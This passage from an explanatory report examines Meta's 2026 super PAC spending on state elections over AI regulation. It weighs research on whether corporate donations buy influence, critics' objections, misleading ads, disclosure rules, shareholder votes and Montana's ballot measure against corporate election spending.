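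These are changes in the chance of winning, not in the share of the vote. Most seats are safe, so an average gain of four points probably reflects a larger effect in the minority of races that are close. The estimate could be too high if something else, such as the shape of new districts, helped Republicans more in the states that had bans. But *After Citizens United* (Abdul-Razzak, Prato and Wolton, 2020) made a similar comparison and also found that the ruling helped Republicans.

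This finding can be true even if the average mailing in a general election persuades nobody. Voters know little about State House candidates, and the ruling also affected who decided to run and how much support they could expect. But the ruling allowed every company and union to spend at once, so the four points do not show what one donor can achieve.

Even an effect that large would be almost impossible to see in a single donor's results. A committee that raised its candidates' chances of winning from 50% to 54% would have to back candidates in about 600 races before the improvement could be clearly distinguished from luck. Meta's two party committees are known to have backed 16 candidates.

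## Objections from candidates and advocates, and the answers to them

Two Democratic candidates for Congress were among the first to criticise Meta's plan after the Times reported it on 18 February 2026. Reed Showalter, running in Illinois' 7th Congressional District, wrote on social media, "We can't afford more corrupt politicians bought by Big Tech", according to Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site. Alex Bores told CNN the same day that technology companies were "terrified" of elected officials holding them to account.

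Meta did not plan to enter either candidate's race. Common Dreams wrongly described the Texas and Illinois races Meta was involved in as congressional. Bores was mostly talking about Leading the Future, which was already attacking him. La Shawn Ford, a state representative who had supported bills to regulate AI and cryptocurrency, won the primary in Showalter's district. Fortune (2026) reported that Fairshake had spent nearly $2.5 million against Ford.

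Catherine Bracy, founder of TechEquity, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, also thought the spending was a sign of weakness. By CalMatters' count, the technology industry's $39 million in 2025 made it California's top political spender, alongside oil and gas. Bracy told the outlet that the companies had to spend so much because they were "on the wrong side of history" and unpopular. Polls on AI and data centres support her claim that they are unpopular, but a company facing dozens of AI bills might spend heavily even if voters liked it.

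### Buying or frightening legislators

Showalter's word "bought" implies a trade of money for votes. Tiffany Muller of End Citizens United came close to this when she told The Texas Tribune (2026) that AI super PACs were "expecting a return on that investment". In the same article, Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, made the subtler argument that officials would probably listen to an industry that spends heavily on elections and "may be afraid of making them angry". Both were speaking mainly about Congress, but their arguments apply equally to a state legislature.

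Meta's policy says it makes no campaign contribution expecting something in return, and there is no public evidence that any candidate promised it a vote. Brian Roberts, the professor who said the committees look for "kindred spirits", argued that if a committee picks people who already agree with it, their later votes do not show that the money changed their minds. He added that new members may have little influence, depending on which party has the majority and which committees they join. Meta's allies in the Texas House faced these limits in November.

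The charge of buying influence fits some of Meta's other gifts better than its election spending. The company gave $5 million towards President Trump's new ballroom, according to a Washington Post report that Anastasakos cites. That is more than Meta's committees are known to have spent on candidates, and Trump was already in office.

### Whether donations pay off for companies

If companies buy valuable favours with donations, their value should rise when the politicians they supported win. *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), by Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch, tested this using data from nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies over more than three decades. According to their summary, published by the Cato Institute, a simple comparison would mislead because the companies that donate to many politicians are often the most prosperous, and they may have prospered for other reasons.

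The researchers therefore looked at very close elections in which a company had given to only one of the candidates. Luck largely decides who wins such a race, so companies that backed a narrow winner should otherwise resemble companies that backed a narrow loser. The study compared the two groups' abnormal stock returns, the part of a share price's movement that the wider market does not explain. The returns were essentially identical, even when the researchers looked only at races for governor, only at large companies or only at elections after *Citizens United*.

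A second test used betting markets to track Senate candidates' chances during the campaign. If investors expected favours, a company's shares should have risen as the candidate it backed became more likely to win. The researchers again found little sign of this.

The study can rule out an average gain of more than 0.3% of a company's value from one more friendly official. Boardroom Alpha, which tracks company boards, lists Meta's market value as $1.8 trillion, and 0.3% of that is $5.4 billion, more than 80 times the election budget. The finding is therefore good evidence against enormous, routine payoffs, but Meta could have made a large profit on $65 million without the study detecting it.

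The study is also weaker evidence about super PACs than about ordinary donations. The Public Affairs Council, an association for companies' political staff, welcomed the result in *No PAC Money Quid Pro Quo*, saying that changing policy is "asking a lot of $10,000 per election cycle". It also noted that the study had limited data from after *Citizens United*. Forge the Future spent $495,000 on Kelly Hancock alone, nearly 50 times that $10,000.

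*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013) found a large effect with a similar method. In close special elections to Congress, the gap between companies that had backed winners and those that had backed losers was 1.7% to 6.8% of their share value. Special elections happen at unusual times, so the market's reaction to them is easier to separate from its reaction to other political news. But they are rare, and a few companies can have a big effect on the average. Even the low end of the range would make one friendly member of Congress worth about $31 billion to Meta, which is hard to believe.

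*Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions*, which predates super PACs, measured share prices when officials changed the rules on political money. The changes affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving, but investors did not seem to expect the affected companies' profits to change. Together with the 2020 study, this result makes it unlikely that ordinary donations regularly bring companies huge returns.

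### Access and control of the agenda

A donor can gain influence without changing anyone's vote. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, reports an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The organisation told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew.

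A meeting gives the donor a chance to persuade an official, but Meta already had many lobbyists who could get meetings. Extra access would be worth less to Meta than to a small company or a local campaign group. That access might matter most with new state legislators, who have few staff to check a lobbyist's claims about a technical bill.

Companies also seem to value politicians who control which bills move forward. In *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?* (2018), Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall studied contributions in 99 state legislative chambers from 1988 to 2014. They found that interest groups shifted considerable amounts of money to legislators who gained power over procedure. Two of the candidates Meta backed in Texas, Morgan Meyer and Cody Harris, fit this pattern because both chaired committees whose work affects data centres.

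This shows what donors want but doesn't establish whether they get it. A committee chair who quietly lets a bill die may be doing a donor a favour or may dislike the bill, and there is no vote to examine afterwards. Share prices would not necessarily reflect a favour either, because investors may never notice it.

### Why a threat is hard to measure

Leading the Future openly threatened other candidates when it attacked Bores in late 2025. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, said, "Bores just happened to be first, but he's not the last", according to Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*. Meta's committees are not known to have attacked any candidates, but a politician could still worry that Meta would spend some of its $65 million supporting an opponent.

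In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan model how an interest group can win a candidate's support by threatening to fund the opponent. If the candidate gives in, the group never has to spend the money, so its recorded spending understates its influence.

The same problem affects studies that compare winners with losers. If both candidates fear the same company, both will treat it well, and the company will do equally well whichever one wins. Such a study would find no effect even if the threat had worked on both.

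Legislators' behaviour cannot show whether Meta's spending deters them, because a frightened legislator may never introduce a bill, and researchers cannot count the bills that were never introduced. Comparing states with and without Meta's money would also mislead, since the company chose states that were already considering laws it disliked. Surveys might help, but politicians have good reasons not to admit that they fear a donor.

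The limited evidence suggests that any fear of the industry's money did not silence state legislators. They kept introducing AI bills in 2026, Illinois taxed targeted advertising less than three months after its primaries, and California assemblymember Josh Lowenthal spoke openly about his fear of the money. Legislators might still have introduced more bills without the money.

Some critics now argue almost the opposite. On 16 November, two organisers wrote in the magazine In These Times that technology companies' donations had "largely backfired" and that about half the members of Congress who took money from Palantir had lost. Many of those members were probably Republicans in a Democratic year, so the money may have had little to do with their defeats. But if politicians come to believe that a company's support loses them votes, they will have less reason to want it or to fear it going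 to an opponent.

### Whether a regulated company should choose its regulators

A company could help decide who becomes a legislator even if its money never changed a legislator's mind. Move to Amend, which campaigns for a constitutional amendment to limit corporate power, argues in *The New Political Kingmakers* that voters, not super PACs, should choose the people who regulate AI, cryptocurrency and gambling. Campaign Legal Center similarly argued on 29 September that when an industry dominates the debate over its own regulation, it drowns out everyone else affected by the result.

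Public Citizen has documented how common this kind of spending has become. *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool, 2026), published on 30 June, describes committees that put their business backers' interests ahead of any party or candidate. Companies had already put $517 million into federal elections for the 2026 cycle, more than in the whole 2024 cycle, and 57% of it came from cryptocurrency, technology and online betting companies. The total rose to about $650 million when Public Citizen (2026) added second-quarter reports. Claypool noted that these federal figures excluded Meta's $65 million.

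Meta's committees fit most of Claypool's description, but they have a single corporate donor, which makes the conflict of interest more obvious. An industry committee at least has to take positions that several competitors can support.

*Citizens United* gave Meta the right to spend this money. Its committees pay for advertising, but voters still choose the winners, and in three of the four Chicago districts where Meta spent money, they chose a candidate it had not backed. But a legal right to spend does not make the spending good for the public, and critics such as Campaign Legal Center think the Court was wrong.

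Meta's defenders can also point out that other interests spend money on state elections. Teachers' unions spend to elect the legislators who set school budgets, and California Leads began partly as a response to unions' strength in Sacramento. Oil companies, landlords and doctors also spent on California's 2026 races. A rule that barred only technology companies from such spending would be hard to defend.

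The comparison with unions has limits, though. Union members elect their leaders, and workers who do not join can refuse to pay for a union's politics. Meta's other shareholders have no such choice. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes but owns only about 14% of the company's economic value, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal posted by the investor network PRI.

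People who want stricter rules also have funding, so voters are less likely to hear only one side. In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. But the group works mostly on Congress, so it has rarely opposed Meta directly. Its best-known donor, Anthropic, is also an AI company with a stake in the rules. Two AI companies on opposite sides are better than one alone, but that does little to satisfy people who think neither should have so much say.

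### Supporting both parties

Paul Jorgensen, who researches campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told The Texas Tribune in the spring that AI committees wanted "some kind of uniform pro-AI message" in both parties. Campaign Legal Center objected that the industry funds sympathetic candidates whatever their party. If the industry succeeded, voters who wanted stricter rules could find that neither party offered them.

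Meta is not known to have supported two opponents in the same race. The money it spent on Republicans in Texas and Democrats in Illinois went to primaries where voters had other candidates to choose from. Companies commonly give to both parties, and Public First does too. A company might reasonably argue that AI policy works better when it does not depend on which party wins.

The objection is stronger where the primary effectively decides who takes office. In California's 67th Assembly District, for example, a committee that Meta and Google funded supported Ada Briceño's Democratic rival. Her defeat in June left Democrats who wanted someone tougher on business without a candidate in November.

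The fear looks exaggerated for the country as a whole. Candidates in both parties campaigned against data centres in the autumn, and Meta's known spending reached too few races to stop them.

### Advertisements that leave out AI

NBC News reported during the primaries that AI-funded groups were running ads about immigration, health care and Trump instead of AI policy, their reason for entering the races. Meta's ad for Hancock likewise focused on taxes and education.

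Semafor (2026) found the same practice across the Illinois primaries in March. Fairshake, a committee funded by cryptocurrency companies, sent voters a mailing that attacked Robert Peters, a Democratic state senator, as a "corporate pawn", although he had campaigned for Bernie Sanders. Peters called this "insulting — not just to me, but to the voters". He had accepted the donations that the mailing mentioned, so it misled people mainly through what it left out.

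The usual defence is that advertisements should discuss what voters care about. Few people chose a Texas comptroller because of AI, and NBC News noted that groups with other interests also avoid mentioning the issue that concerns them. An accurate advertisement about a candidate's tax record can still help someone decide how to vote. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman who benefited from Fairshake's attacks on a rival for the Senate, instead told Semafor that the rival's supporters were hypocritical because several super PACs had helped her too. He added that he would prefer "a different campaign finance world".

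These replies show that the practice is common and legal, but the sponsor is still not being honest about its motive. An advertisement about schools, paid for by a company worried about AI laws, gives voters almost no information about those laws, even though one argument for protecting corporate political speech is that it informs voters.

A law that required sponsors to name themselves could hardly require them to state their motives, so opponents and reporters have to explain those. Demi Palecek's campaign did so when it attacked Meta's support for Adam Braun. Braun's campaign did not immediately respond, according to The Chicagoland Journal.

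### Committee names that hide the donor

The Texas Tribune complained that AI committees had obscured their connection to the industry with generic names. Its examples, "Jobs and Democracy" and "Defending Our Values", both belong to Public First, whose side of the regulation debate campaigns for more openness from AI companies. Groups on both sides therefore use such names.

Meta was more open than many political donors. It appears as the donor in official filings, whereas nonprofits such as Public First Action do not have to name their donors.

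But few voters look at filings, and some records on Meta's committees became public only after people had voted in the primaries.

This problem is easier to fix than the others. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court also voted 8–1 to uphold rules requiring sponsors to identify themselves. Other states could follow California and require advertisements to name a committee's largest donors. Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure and stricter rules to keep outside groups independent of candidates. Stricter independence rules would probably affect Meta less, because its committees could have done everything they are known to have done without talking to a candidate.

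### Meta's shareholders

Shareholders can ask a company to disclose or justify its political spending by putting a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. Meta's shareholders considered ten investor proposals on 27 May 2026, and none was about political spending, according to Boardroom Alpha's copy of the company's filing. The subjects included AI data, executive pay, child safety and climate commitments. Barchart reported that all ten failed.

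The absence of a proposal does not prove that investors were content. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped reviewing companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot. None of the seven proposals that Amazon wanted to exclude reached a vote.

A shareholder proposal on Meta's election spending would have had almost no chance of passing, because Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes. A proposal to give each share an equal vote received about 26% of the total, which probably means most of the other shareholders' votes were in favour. Such a vote can embarrass Meta's leaders but cannot force them to change course.

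### Bills and ballot measures against corporate election money

Campaigners in Montana, led by former state elections regulator Jeff Mangan, tried to get around *Citizens United* by changing what powers corporations have. States create corporations and decide those powers, so the campaigners argued that a state could stop giving corporations the power to spend money on elections, without regulating anyone's speech.

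The first version was a constitutional amendment. On 6 January 2026 the Montana Supreme Court upheld the attorney general's finding that it was legally insufficient (Mabie, 2026, *Montana Supreme Court upholds AG finding that ballot issue is legally insufficient*). Two days later the organisers filed a new version as an ordinary law, Initiative 194. According to Ballotpedia, a company that broke it would lose all its privileges to do business in the state.

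Business groups sued to stop the new version, but the state's Supreme Court unanimously refused to judge its constitutionality before a vote, according to News From The States. Bloomberg Government's *Political Dark Money Limits Clear Hurdles in Hawaii, Montana* reported that the court also rejected an argument that the measure covered two subjects, corporations' powers and their rights. Tom Moore, who helped develop the idea, considered this a major victory because the plan depends on separating powers from rights.

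Issue One said that Montanans would vote on the measure in November. A poll it commissioned the year before found 74% in favour and 11% opposed, though voters had not yet heard a campaign against it. Approval would not settle whether the measure is constitutional. The US Supreme Court struck down Montana's previous ban in 2012, and judges might see the new one as the same restriction reworded. Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United* cited a more hopeful view that even the current Court would hesitate to turn corporate law into a First Amendment question.

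The ban would apply to unions and nonprofits as well as companies, according to The Nation (2026). That answers the complaint that reformers single out business, but the ban would also restrict groups that campaign for stricter AI rules. Wealthy individuals could still spend as much as they liked, so Zuckerberg could pay for advertisements himself, as Sergey Brin and Chris Larsen did in California.

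Legislators introduced similar plans in 14 states in 2026, and all but Hawaii's failed to advance. Meta's committees have no known spending in Montana, so even a successful ban there would have had little effect on the $65 million. It would matter to Meta mainly as a model for larger states.

Claypool lists three proposals in Congress: the Abolish Super PACs Act, the DISCLOSE Act, which would make political groups disclose more of their donors, and a constitutional amendment to overturn *Citizens United*. Federal campaign laws mostly cover federal elections, so the first two would probably leave much of Meta's state spending unaffected. An amendment could cover it, but would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress and approval by 38 states.
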